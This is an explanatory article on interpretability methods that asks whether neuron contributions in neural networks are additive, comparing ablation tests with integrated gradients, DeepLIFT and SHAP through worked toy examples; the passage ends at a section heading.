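# Do Neuron Contributions Add Up? Additivity in Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, SHAP and Ablation Tests

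## Neurons, ablation and the question of additivity

Neuron attribution is a family of methods that explain a neural network's output by scoring how much each neuron contributed to it. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) call the scoring of a model's internal parts component attribution, and group it with two related practices, scoring the features of an input and scoring the examples in a training set. Researchers apply neuron attribution mostly to language models, to find which of several hundred thousand neurons are responsible for a refusal, a recalled fact or a choice of verb form. They tend to add the scores, or to rank the neurons and treat the top-ranked ones as a group. Both steps assume additivity, which means that a neuron contributes the same amount whether or not the other neurons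 are still working.

### The residual stream and its neurons

A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers for each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the name "residual stream" for this vector. The vector starts as an embedding, a learned vector that represents the token. Each layer then has an attention block, which moves information between positions, and an MLP block (multilayer perceptron, also called feed-forward), which processes each position separately. Each block takes the current vector as input and adds its output to it. The residual stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier blocks.

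The MLP block breaks down further, into neurons. In most recent models these are gated, and Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, give a plain description of one. The neuron has three weight vectors, here written g (gate), u (input) and w (output). If x is the normalised residual stream at some position, the neuron's activation is

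a = Swish(g · x) × (u · x)

and the neuron adds the vector a × w to the residual stream. Swish(z) is z times the logistic function of z, so it stays close to z for large positive z and close to zero for strongly negative z. The second factor can have either sign, so the same neuron adds w on some inputs and subtracts it on others. The direction w never changes; only the amount does.

"Neuron" here means an inner activation of an MLP block, though some older work used it for a coordinate of the block's output. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on Llama 3.1 8B and found that inner activations gave circuits (small sets of components that carry a behaviour) about a hundred times smaller than output coordinates did.

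After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into logits, one raw score for each token in its vocabulary, which determine the probability of each possible next token. Explaining a behaviour requires a single number, usually the difference between two logits. Arora and colleagues give the model the words "The parents" and subtract the logit of "is" from the logit of "are". A difference is useful because it stays the same when every logit rises by the same amount, which also leaves the probabilities unchanged. The number can also cover sets of tokens. To study refusals, *Perturbation Probing* (Liu, Li and Wu, 2026) averages the logits of words that open a refusal, such as "Sorry", and subtracts the average for words that open a compliant answer, such as "Sure". F denotes whichever output score is chosen.

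*Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) writes a token's logit as an exact sum of signed terms, one for each neuron and each attention channel, plus a share that comes directly from the embeddings. This doesn't guarantee that the effects of removing neurons add up, because the sum describes only one run of the model. Removing a neuron changes the vector that later layers receive, so the other terms may change too. Finding out whether they do requires running the model again without that neuron.

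### Taking a neuron out

Ablation means replacing a neuron's activation with another value and rerunning the rest of the model. The replacement value is hard to choose. Zero ablation uses zero, mean ablation uses the neuron's average activation over a collection of inputs, and resample ablation uses its activation on a different input.

Setting a neuron to zero means it adds nothing, but zero is still an arbitrary point, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) notes, and it can push the model far from any state it reached in training. Mean and resample ablation keep the model closer to those states, but they remove only what varies across the chosen inputs and leave what is constant.

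*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) gives an example of the difference. Yavuz asked Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capital cities, each with two options, and selected 12 neurons by their effect under zero ablation. Setting all twelve to zero cut the logit difference between the right and wrong options by 27%. Giving them the values they take on other capital questions left it almost unchanged, because these neurons barely vary from question to question. Their activations had a median size of 2.53 and typically differed from their own average by only 0.12. The answer depends on these activations being present, but there is no sign that they carry information about the particular question. In a second task, with questions that need two facts in a row, Yavuz selected other neurons and found the two ablations about equally damaging.

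Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, argue that replacing a neuron's value deletes the information it carried about the input and may also insert misleading information, which they call spoofing. To estimate the effect of spoofing, they searched for the constant replacement that does the least harm. On a task in which GPT-2 small completes a sentence with the right person's name, the best constant for the median component did 11% as much harm as zero ablation, 33% as much as mean ablation and 18% as much as resampling. So spoofing accounted for most of the harm that the three ordinary methods measured on this task. The components were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, so the percentages may not apply to single neurons.

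The disagreement is sometimes smaller. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares zero and mean ablation on whole circuits of neurons and finds that the resulting drops in accuracy correlate at 0.80 to 0.98. Still, each type of ablation defines its own effect, so anything calculated from these effects depends on the type used. Two neurons can be additive under resampling but interact under zero ablation. Comparing the effect of ablating one neuron with that of ablating two therefore makes sense only if both ablations use the same replacement rule.

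### Single effects, joint effects and interaction

Fix the input, the output score and the type of ablation. Write F(S) for the output score with every neuron in the set S ablated, and F(∅) for the score of the intact model. The joint effect of S is

Δ(S) = F(∅) − F(S)

and the single effect Δ(i) is the same thing for one neuron. A positive effect means that the neuron was holding F up. Effects are additive if, for any set of neurons, the joint effect equals the sum of the single effects. For two neurons the shortfall or excess is the interaction:

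I(i,j) = Δ({i,j}) − Δ(i) − Δ(j)

There is a second way to look for trouble, which is to ask whether ablating neuron i changes what neuron j contributes. It sounds like a different question. With i already ablated, the effect of ablating j as well is F({i}) − F({i,j}). Add and subtract F(∅):

F({i}) − F({i,j}) = [F(∅) − F({i,j})] − [F(∅) − F({i})] = Δ({i,j}) − Δ(i)

Ablating i changes j's effect from Δ(j) to Δ({i,j}) − Δ(i). The difference is Δ({i,j}) − Δ(i) − Δ(j), which is I(i,j) again. The pair is therefore additive exactly when ablating i leaves j's effect unchanged, and one measurement tests both. The formula is also symmetric in i and j, so if ablating i raises j's effect by some amount, ablating j raises i's effect by the same amount. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) uses the same identity to interpret interactions between attention heads.

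Four runs of the model are enough for a pair. The numbers here are invented:

| Ablated | F | Effect Δ |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 4.0 | – |
| A | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| A and B | 1.6 | 2.4 |

The single effects add up to 1.8 but the joint effect is 2.4, so I(A,B) = +0.6. Ablating either one has an effect 0.6 larger when the other is already ablated. The effect of ablating B rises from 0.8 in the intact model to 3.0 − 1.6 = 1.4 after A is ablated, and the effect of ablating A rises from 1.0 to 3.2 − 1.6 = 1.6 after B is ablated.

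A positive interaction, then, means that each neuron matters more when the other is absent. In the extreme case, the two neurons are perfect substitutes, so each has a single effect of zero and only ablating both does damage. A negative interaction means that each neuron matters less when the other is absent. For example, if A is useful only as B's input and B needs that input, ablating either one does all the damage, and ablating the other as well adds none. Interaction indices in game theory usually measure what happens as players join rather than leave, so for two neurons they give the same number with the opposite sign.

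Averaging can hide interactions. Researchers usually average F over many prompts, and the identities still hold because they involve only addition and subtraction. But if a pair's interaction is +0.6 on half the prompts and −0.6 on the other half, it averages to zero, and the pair looks additive even though it isn't additive on any single prompt.

### Three neurons and beyond

Add a third neuron, C, to the example. There are now eight possible sets and eight values of F. The last column gives the new term that each set brings in:

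| Ablated | F | Effect Δ | New term |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 4.0 | – | – |
| A | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 3.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| C | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A and B | 1.6 | 2.4 | +0.6 |
| A and C | 2.7 | 1.3 | −0.2 |
| B and C | 2.7 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| A, B and C | 1.5 | 2.5 | −0.2 |

For each pair, the new term is the interaction defined above. For the triple, it is the measured joint effect minus the sum of the smaller terms. The single effects sum to 2.3 and the pair interactions to 0.4, which predicts a joint effect of 2.7. The measured effect is 2.5, so the third-order term is −0.2. This term is also the change in the interaction between A and B once C is ablated. With C ablated, ablating A or B alone lowers F by 0.8, from 3.5 to 2.7, and ablating both lowers it by 2.0, to 1.5. The interaction is therefore 2.0 − 1.6 = 0.4, down from 0.6 with C intact.

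The same bookkeeping works for sets of any size, and mathematicians call it the Möbius expansion. The joint effect of S is the sum, over every non-empty subset T of S, of one term I(T), where

I(T) = sum over all subsets R of T of (−1)^(|T| − |R|) × Δ(R)

and |T| is the number of neurons in T. For one neuron I(T) is the single effect, for two it is the interaction, and from three upwards it is a higher-order interaction. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove this split for transformers, and Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, use it too. It holds exactly and requires no assumption about the model, since it only rearranges measured values of F. Additivity of effects is the special case in which every term beyond the single effects is zero.

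Gong and colleagues also derive the corollary that a neuron's effect after a set of other neurons has been ablated equals its single effect plus all the interaction terms, of every order, between it and members of that set. In the table, ablating C from the intact model has an effect of 0.5. Ablating it after A and B has an effect of 1.6 − 1.5 = 0.1, which matches the result of adding the interaction terms to its single effect, 0.5 − 0.2 + 0.0 − 0.2 = 0.1.

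Interactions of opposite sign can partly cancel, making the effects look nearly additive. Here the three single effects sum to 2.3 and the joint effect is 2.5, although A and B interact by 0.6. Ablating neurons singly and in pairs can also fail to reveal an interaction among three. If three neurons are substitutes, so that any one of them is enough, ablating one or two does nothing. Every single effect and pair interaction is then zero, and the whole effect is in the third-order term.

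*ApproxBrain* (2026) measures interactions among three neurons outside language models, in a simulated network whose wiring follows a connectome, a map of the connections in a nervous system. A walking task depends on these three neurons. One pair interacts strongly, at −0.89 on the study's scale of damage, because removing either neuron already destroys the task. The other two pairs come out between −0.06 and −0.10, and the third-order term is +0.058, so the single and pairwise effects account for nearly all of the damage. In general, nobody can know this without measuring, and the number of combinations to test grows quickly with the size of the group. Yavuz could run all 4,096 subsets of his 12 neurons, but a group of 50 has 1,225 pairs, 19,600 triples and about 10^15 subsets in all.

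### What people do with the scores

Liu and colleagues score every neuron in the model and keep the 50 with the largest scores as the candidate circuit for a behaviour such as refusing a harmful request. Their derivation starts from the approximation that the change in F equals the sum of the neurons' scores. Arora and colleagues also build their circuits by adding the highest-scoring neurons one at a time until they reach the number they want. Vaidyanathan and colleagues observe that nearly every study of this kind uses scores for single components to choose or ablate sets of components.

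Both of these neuron studies then intervene on the chosen neurons, or on all the others, as a group. A joint ablation measures Δ(S) directly, including interactions, so it does not rely on any assumption about additivity. However, it cannot correct errors in the selection. If two neurons are perfect substitutes, ablating either one alone has no effect, so a ranking by single effects puts both at the bottom, and later tests of the top 50 will not add them back. The joint effect also does not determine how to divide the credit among the 50.

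A group of neurons can have an unexpected effect even if the neurons don't interact. Liu and colleagues found that ablating 50 neurons, chosen only by how much their activations changed, had less effect than ablating 10. They attributed this to some of the additional neurons pushing F the other way, which can happen even when effects are perfectly additive. The forum post *do we need sparsity afterall* describes another ambiguous case. Its author copied selected activations from a prompt about San Francisco into one about Dallas, in the model Gemma-2-2B, to move the answer from Austin towards Sacramento. The summed scores predicted a shift of 7.70 logits, but the measured shift was 5.71. The scores came from gradients, which are reliable only for small changes, and one neuron accounted for 70 to 80% of the prediction. Much of the gap could therefore come from that neuron's own nonlinear response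 rather than from interactions with the others. Distinguishing between these explanations would require measuring each neuron's effect separately.

Liu and colleagues explicitly assume that ablating neuron i does not change neuron j's contribution. By the identity above, this means I(i,j) = 0 for every pair. They also say that all neuron-level attribution methods share this assumption, and cite the papers behind integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and SHAP, three widely used formulas for dividing a model's output among its inputs or neurons.

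## What integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and SHAP assume about interactions

The word "additivity" refers to three different properties in the literature, and only one of them restricts how neurons may interact. Whether integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and SHAP all assume additivity depends on which property is meant.

### Three properties with one name

Each method compares the model's output with its output at a baseline, a reference input or activation that represents the absence of information. Completeness means that the scores sum to the difference between the two outputs. The DeepLIFT paper, *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), calls this property summation-to-delta. The SHAP paper, *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), calls it local accuracy. According to *Explainable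 AI for Trees* (2019), game theorists call local accuracy "additivity". This is confusing because they also use that word for the linearity axiom.

The linearity axiom relates the scores of different models, not of different neurons. If one model is a weighted sum of two others, its scores must be the same weighted sum of their scores. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) gives the example of an ensemble whose members vote. The axiom is also convenient for language models, because when F is the difference between two logits, a neuron's score for F is its score for the first logit minus its score for the second.

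Additivity of effects, the condition from the previous section, means that the joint effect of any set of neurons equals the sum of their single effects.

Integrated gradients can satisfy completeness and linearity even when ablation effects don't add up. Take f = ab, with both activations at 1 and a baseline of 0. Integrated gradients gives each neuron 0.5, so the scores sum to the full output of 1, and doubling f would double both scores. But ablating either neuron alone removes the whole output, as does ablating both. The single effects sum to 2 and the joint effect is 1, so the interaction is −1.

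Lundberg and Lee's name for their family of methods, "additive feature attribution", adds to the muddle. They define an explanation as a simplified model

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₙzₙ

where zᵢ is 1 if input i is present and 0 if it is absent. This explanation is additive by construction. However, local accuracy requires g to match the real model only when every input is present. For the subsets in between, g can be badly wrong without breaking any of the rules.

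### Integrated gradients

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) starts from a weakness of ordinary gradients. A gradient measures how fast the output changes at the actual input, so it can be zero even if the input matters. The paper's example is f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) equals z for positive z and zero otherwise. As x increases from 0, f rises from 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat, so the gradient at x = 2 is zero.

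Integrated gradients avoids this by averaging the gradient over the whole line from the baseline x′ to the input x:

IG(i) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ dα, with the gradient taken at x′ + α(x − x′)

In practice, one picks evenly spaced points on the line, computes the gradient at each, and multiplies the average by the distance input i has moved. Sundararajan and colleagues report using 20 to 300 gradient computations.

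Completeness follows from basic calculus. A small step dα along the line changes f by the sum, over all inputs, of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ × dα. Adding up these changes along the whole line shows that the scores sum to f(x) − f(x′). The proof requires f to be continuous and differentiable almost everywhere, but it doesn't require the inputs to act independently. All inputs move together along the line, so each input's gradient depends on the current values of the others.

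### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT replaces gradients with ratios of finite changes. It runs the model once on a reference input and once on the actual input, and records how much each neuron's activation differs between the two. If a neuron's activation differs by δx, and this difference contributes an amount C to the change in a later neuron, the multiplier between the two neurons is C/δx. Multipliers combine like derivatives under the chain rule, by multiplying along each route between two neurons and adding up the routes. A single backward pass therefore gives every neuron's contribution to the output.

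For a linear layer, the multiplier is the weight. For a nonlinearity with one input, y = r(u), Shrikumar and colleagues offer two rules. The Rescale rule uses the overall ratio, δy/δu. The RevealCancel rule first splits δu into its positive part p and its negative part q. With u⁰ as the reference value of u, it then computes

δy⁺ = ½[r(u⁰ + p) − r(u⁰)] + ½[r(u⁰ + q + p) − r(u⁰ + q)]

δy⁻ = ½[r(u⁰ + q) − r(u⁰)] + ½[r(u⁰ + p + q) − r(u⁰ + p)]

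and uses δy⁺/p and δy⁻/q as separate multipliers. Each part gets the average of its effect alone and its effect after the other part is already there.

The function min(x₁, x₂) shows why DeepLIFT has a second rule, RevealCancel. A network can compute this function as x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Suppose x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, with references of zero. The ReLU's input is then −2 and its output is 0, the same as at the reference, so the Rescale multiplier is 0. Rescale therefore gives x₁ a contribution of 1 and x₂ a contribution of 0. But setting either input to 0 would make the output 0, so both matter. Under RevealCancel, the positive and negative changes in the ReLU's input are p = 1 and q = −3, which contribute δy⁺ = ½ and δy⁻ = −½ to its output. The network subtracts the ReLU's output from x₁, so x₁ gets 1 − ½ = ½ and x₂ also gets ½.

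Shrikumar and colleagues saw the same problem in a network trained on simulated DNA sequences, where one label required two short patterns to occur together. Integrated gradients and the Rescale rule sometimes missed one of the two patterns. Using RevealCancel in the fully connected layer corrected this.

DeepLIFT can give different scores to two networks that compute exactly the same function, a problem integrated gradients avoids. Sundararajan and colleagues explain that DeepLIFT uses ratios of finite changes, which don't obey the ordinary chain rule. DeepLIFT's two rules also cover only nonlinearities with a single input. A gated neuron multiplies two quantities, so applying DeepLIFT to most current language models requires a further rule.

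### Shapley values and SHAP

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a group's earnings among its members. Let v(S) be the model's output when only the inputs in S are present. The score of input i is

φ(i) = sum over all sets S without i of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The inputs can be switched from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time, in n! possible orders. With these weights, the Shapley value of input i is the average, over all these orders, of how much the output changes when input i is switched.

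With two neurons there are only two orders, and the link to ablation is direct. If neuron a switches on last, the change is its single effect, Δ(a). If it switches on first, the change is its effect with b already ablated, which the previous section showed to be Δ(a) + I(a,b). The average is

φ(a) = Δ(a) + ½ I(a,b)

So for a pair, the Shapley value equals the single effect only when the interaction is zero.

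SHAP needs a definition of an absent input, so Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the model's expected output given the values of the inputs in S. This is hard to compute, and they list feature independence and model linearity as "optional assumptions" that simplify it. Feature independence means that the value of one input carries no information about another. It is a condition on the data, so it can hold even when the model has many interactions. Model linearity does imply additive effects, but Lundberg and Lee use it here only to replace the average output with the output at the average input.

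*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, distinguishes the conditional definition of v(S) from simpler ones that replace the missing inputs with baseline values. Ablation experiments use the simpler kind because the researcher sets the activations directly, so they need neither of SHAP's optional assumptions.

### From inputs to hidden neurons

All three papers are mostly about scoring inputs, such as pixels or words, but each formula has a version for hidden neurons. For integrated gradients, the best-known version is conductance, a proposal by Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan. It takes the integrated gradient of every input and keeps only the part that flows through neuron y:

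Cond(y) = sum over i of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂y)(∂y/∂xᵢ) dα

Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed that this simplifies. On the straight line, xᵢ − x′ᵢ is the rate at which input i changes with α. By the chain rule, the sum over inputs of that rate times ∂y/∂xᵢ is the rate at which y changes. What remains is

Cond(y) = ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂y)(dy/dα) dα

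This is integrated gradients applied to the hidden layer, along the curve that the hidden activations follow as the input moves in a straight line. Sundararajan and colleagues had already extended integrated gradients to curved paths, calling the result path integrated gradients, and shown that it satisfies completeness. Computing a neuron's contribution means multiplying the gradient at each step by the change in the neuron's activation since the previous step, then adding up the products.

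*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly different formula as a baseline for language models. It averages the gradient over the steps and multiplies by the neuron's total change in activation. The two formulas agree if the activation changes at a constant rate. Otherwise, this formula's scores may not sum exactly to the change in output.

DeepLIFT needs no new formula for neurons in intermediate layers, because Shrikumar and colleagues' original statement of summation-to-delta already covers them. The backward pass stops at the layer of interest.

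Neuron Shapley computes Shapley values with neurons as the players, where v(S) is the output with every neuron outside S ablated. An exact calculation needs all 2ⁿ subsets of the n neurons, which is feasible for Yavuz's 12 neurons but not for a whole model. Sampling random orders requires fewer runs, but each order still takes about one run per neuron, and Liu and colleagues count 350,208 MLP neurons in one of their models.

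### Three functions with the same scores

Take two hidden neurons with activations a = b = 1, a baseline of 0 for both, and three possible functions for the rest of the network:

| | 0.5a + 0.5b | 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b) | ReLU(a + b − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output, both intact | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Output, one ablated | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Output, both ablated | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Single effect of each | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
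| Joint effect | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Interaction | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Integrated gradients, each | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| DeepLIFT Rescale, each | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value, each | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the first function the neurons work separately, in the second they are substitutes, and in the third both are necessary.

The scores for the first function are its coefficients. For the other two, integrated gradients raises both activations together from 0 to 1, so a + b = 2α. The second function's gradient with respect to each neuron is 1 until a + b reaches 1, halfway along the path, and 0 after that. The third function's gradient is 0 for the first half of the path and 1 for the rest. The average gradient for each neuron is therefore 0.5 in both cases. Conductance gives the same result as long as both activations rise at the same rate when the input moves.

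In the second function, the ReLU's input falls by 2 from the reference, from 1 to −1, and its output falls by 1, from 1 to 0, so DeepLIFT's Rescale multiplier is ½. Each neuron gets 0.5, because the minus sign before its activation cancels the one before the ReLU. In the third function, the ReLU's input rises by 2 and its output by 1, so the multiplier is again ½. The RevealCancel rule gives the same contributions in both functions, because both neurons push the ReLU's input in the same direction.

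A Shapley value averages a neuron's contribution over the orders in which the neurons can switch on. In the second function, the neuron that switches on first adds 1 and the other adds 0. In the third, the neuron that switches on first adds 0 and the other adds 1. Each neuron goes first in half of the orders, so each gets 0.5 in both functions.

The same agreement holds for any function f that treats a and b alike and rises from 0 to 1 when both switch on. A method that satisfies completeness and gives identical neurons identical scores must give 0.5 to each. But the output with one neuron ablated can be any number s, which makes each single effect 1 − s and the interaction 2s − 1. The interaction can therefore take any value while the scores stay at 0.5, so the scores don't show whether the effects add up.

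Shrikumar and colleagues used the second function to argue for DeepLIFT. They noted that setting either input to zero leaves the output unchanged, and concluded that perturbation methods may underestimate the importance of such inputs. They considered a score of 0.5 an advantage where ablation gives 0. The difference means that the score measures something different from the ablation.

### How each method divides an interaction

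If neurons interact and the scores still sum to the total, the scores must include the interactions. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023) shows how they are included. The paper expands the model's output as a Taylor series around the baseline, which gives a sum of terms such as 3a, 2ab and a²b. Terms with only one variable add up to that variable's independent effect, and terms that contain exactly the variables in a set S add up to that set's interaction effect, J(S). The output is the baseline output plus all of these effects, and each of the fourteen methods amounts to a rule for dividing the effects among the variables.

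Their toy example is a scene classifier whose output is 3 × book + 2 × desk × lamp × book, where each variable is 1 if the object is in the picture and 0 otherwise. With all three present, the output is 5. The Shapley value splits the interaction term, 2, equally among the three objects, so the book gets 3⅔ and the desk and lamp get ⅔ each. Occlusion-1 removes one object at a time and attributes the whole interaction to each of them, so the book gets 5 and the desk and lamp get 2 each, which sum to 9.

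Occlusion-1 scores are the same as single ablation effects. Their sum counts each interaction once for every neuron in it, so the scores violate completeness unless the interactions happen to cancel.

J(S) is defined by adding neurons to the baseline, so J = −I for a pair, and a neuron's independent effect is its effect when the other is already ablated. In the second function above, each neuron has an independent effect of 1, and J is −1. In the third, each has an independent effect of 0, and J is +1. Each neuron's score is its independent effect plus half of J, which is 1 − ½ = ½ in the second function and 0 + ½ = ½ in the third.

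The Shapley rule is equally simple in terms of ablation. Each I(T) goes in equal shares to the members of T:

φ(i) = sum over all sets T that contain i of I(T) / |T|

In the three-neuron example from the previous section, the single effects were 1.0, 0.8 and 0.5, the pair interactions were +0.6, −0.2 and 0.0, and the third-order term was −0.2. Neuron A's score is 1.0 + 0.3 − 0.1 − 0.07 = 1.13. B's is 1.03 and C's is 0.33, and the three scores sum to the joint effect of 2.5. The scores of A and B sum to 2.17, but ablating both has an effect of 2.4. The sum is too low because the two scores include shares of the negative terms that involve C, which don't apply when C is intact. For instance, half of the −0.2 interaction between A and C is subtracted from A's score.

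Integrated gradients divides each Taylor term among its variables in proportion to their exponents. The term ab is split equally because both exponents are 1. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, consider x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ with both variables at 2 and a baseline of 0. Integrated gradients gives x₁ 100/101 of the output and x₂ 1/101, while the Shapley value gives each variable half. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that integrated gradients is the only baseline method that splits such terms this way and satisfies a continuity condition. They also report that other researchers had found counterexamples to the uniqueness argument in the 2017 paper.

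Integrated gradients and the Shapley value also divide credit differently for the min function. Ablating either input, or both, takes the output from 1 to 0, so the interaction is −1. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the smaller input, while the Shapley value splits it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring one answer over the other "seems somewhat subjective".

DeepLIFT is harder to classify because it works one layer at a time. Deng and colleagues prove that, from one layer to the next, its Rescale rule divides interactions as integrated gradients does. Its RevealCancel rule first separates the neurons that raise the next unit's value from those that lower it. The rule splits any interaction involving both groups equally between them, then divides each half within its group according to the neurons' exponents. These results cover single steps between layers,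 so they don't establish how DeepLIFT divides interactions across a deep network.

The analysis has other limits. A Taylor series requires a smooth function, and ReLU has a corner at zero, so Deng and colleagues reason about smoothed versions of it. Swish, the usual choice in gated neurons, is already smooth. They checked the formulas for seven methods on a small network with sigmoid units, using only first- and second-order terms. The predicted scores differed from the actual ones by at most 2.7% on average, but the baseline in this test was a small random perturbation of the input, so a short series was likely to work well.

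Methods often disagree, partly because they use different rules for sharing interactions and partly because they use different baselines and definitions of absence. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Under any rule, n scores cannot preserve 2ⁿ − 1 separate effects and interactions, so nobody can tell from the scores alone which neurons interact.

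### Adding scores across layers and over subsets

Completeness applies to one layer at a time. Suppose an early neuron a feeds a later neuron c, and the output depends only on c. Both have a score of 1, since the whole change in output passes through each of them. The scores add up to 2, although the output changes by only 1, because adding scores across layers counts the same effect once at every layer. In an ablation test, the two neurons have an interaction of −1.

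Even within a layer, the sum of the neurons' scores covers the total change only if the layer carries everything the output depends on. Shrikumar and colleagues include this condition in their definition. The MLP neurons in one layer of a transformer don't meet it, because the residual stream carries information past them. If only those neurons are moved from their baseline to their actual activations, with everything earlier held fixed, their scores sum to the joint effect of ablating them all.

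Researchers usually want to know about a few neurons, not a whole layer. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Ceolini and colleagues, 2017) defines a formal requirement for such subsets, called Sensitivity-n. A method satisfies it if, for every subset of n features, the scores sum to the change in output when those features are removed. When n is the total number of features, Sensitivity-n is the same as completeness. None of the methods the paper compared satisfies Sensitivity-n for every n.

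For n = 1, each score has to equal its feature's individual effect. For n = 2, the sum of two individual effects then has to equal the pair's joint effect. A method can meet both requirements only if pairs don't interact, and the same argument extends to larger sets. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) therefore uses a weaker measure, the correlation between summed scores and actual changes over random subsets. That correlation can be high even when the sums are consistently too large or too small.

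Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje ran an early test of this kind on hidden neurons. They used a network with two convolutional layers that classified handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, and an all-black image as the baseline. In each layer they picked the 10% of neurons whose activations differed most from their baseline values, and set all of these to the baseline together. The output was the score of the top class before the softmax, minus the average over all classes. They then compared the actual change in this output with the sum of the ablated neurons' scores. The mean absolute errors were:

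| Method | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron integrated gradients, 10 steps | 457.9 | 255.5 |
| Neuron integrated gradients, 100 steps | 458.5 | 255.7 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale only | 454.4 | 255.1 |
| DeepLIFT, default rules | 422.2 | 145.7 |
| Gradient × difference from baseline | 457.3 | 255.3 |

Taking ten times as many steps barely changed the error of integrated gradients, so the error did not come from a crude approximation of the integral. Integrated gradients would have predicted the output exactly if it had been a sum of separate functions, one for each neuron, so the error came from interactions. Multiplying the gradient by the change in activation did just as well without satisfying completeness, so completeness over the whole layer did not help predict the effect of a tenth of it. The default version of DeepLIFT, which uses RevealCancel in the fully connected layer,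 had a 43% smaller error than integrated gradients in the second layer but only an 8% smaller error in the first.

The experiment is mainly of historical interest. It covers one small image classifier, and the paper gives no average change in output to compare the errors with, so readers cannot tell whether an error of 146 is small.

### Do all neuron-level methods assume independence?

Liu and colleagues say that integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and SHAP all assume that neuron contributions add up. Their appendix extends the claim to activation patching, which copies an activation from another input and reruns the model. They argue that if a neuron's importance changes when another neuron changes, a list of the 50 most important neurons depends on which other neurons are present.

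The definitions of integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and SHAP allow for interactions. The completeness proof for integrated gradients holds for functions with any amount of interaction. The Shapley formula averages over subsets because, as Lundberg and Lee explain, "the effect of withholding a feature depends on other features in the model". Shrikumar and colleagues designed RevealCancel to reveal dependencies that other methods miss. Deng and colleagues hold that a good method should allocate every interaction fully to the neurons involved, and find that Shapley values, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT Rescale all do so. Activation patching also doesn't need to assume that interactions are absent, because a single effect is a correct measurement of what one patch does to an otherwise intact model.

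Liu and colleagues' formula doesn't strictly need it either. They run the model on two versions of a prompt, multiply each neuron's change in activation by its direct effect on F, and add up the products. Both activations come from complete runs, so if one neuron influences another, the second neuron's measured change already includes that influence. The sum is approximate for other reasons, such as leaving out the attention blocks.

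The assumption arises when someone uses the scores to predict the effect of an ablation. Reading a score of 0.5 as "removing this neuron lowers F by 0.5" is correct for the first of the three functions and wrong for the other two. Summing scores to predict the effect of removing a subset of neurons has the same problem, as the MNIST test showed. Arora, Acharya and colleagues cite a more general theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues, which shows that any method satisfying both completeness and linearity can fail to beat random guessing at inferring how a model responds to local changes in its input. The theorem does not establish how often this happens in trained networks.

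Choosing neurons by rank can also fail, even when every score is exact. Suppose we add a third neuron to the substitutes, so that f = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b) + 0.4c, with c = 1. The Shapley values are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. Keeping the top two neurons, a and b, gives an output of 1, but the best two-neuron circuit is a and c, which gives the full 1.4. The Shapley values are the same if a and b are both necessary, so that f = ReLU(a + b − 1) + 0.4c. In that case, ablating the top two lowers the output by 1, while ablating a and c lowers it by 1.4.

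So Liu and colleagues are right about their own use of the scores, choosing 50 neurons to ablate together. If effects are additive, each neuron's Shapley value equals the effect of ablating that neuron alone, and the 50 neurons with the largest scores are also the group of 50 with the largest joint effect. Whether effects are additive depends on the network and can't be determined from an attribution formula, so Liu and colleagues tried to find out by ablating neurons in pairs.

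## How interactions between neurons arise inside a transformer

Before measuring any pairs of neurons, Liu and colleagues argued from the transformer's architecture that neuron contributions should add up. They claimed that two neurons in the same layer cannot interact, and that two neurons in different layers interact only slightly if each has a small effect. Their argument for the first claim omits a step, and the second claim is true of many pairs but not all.

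### Two neurons in the same layer

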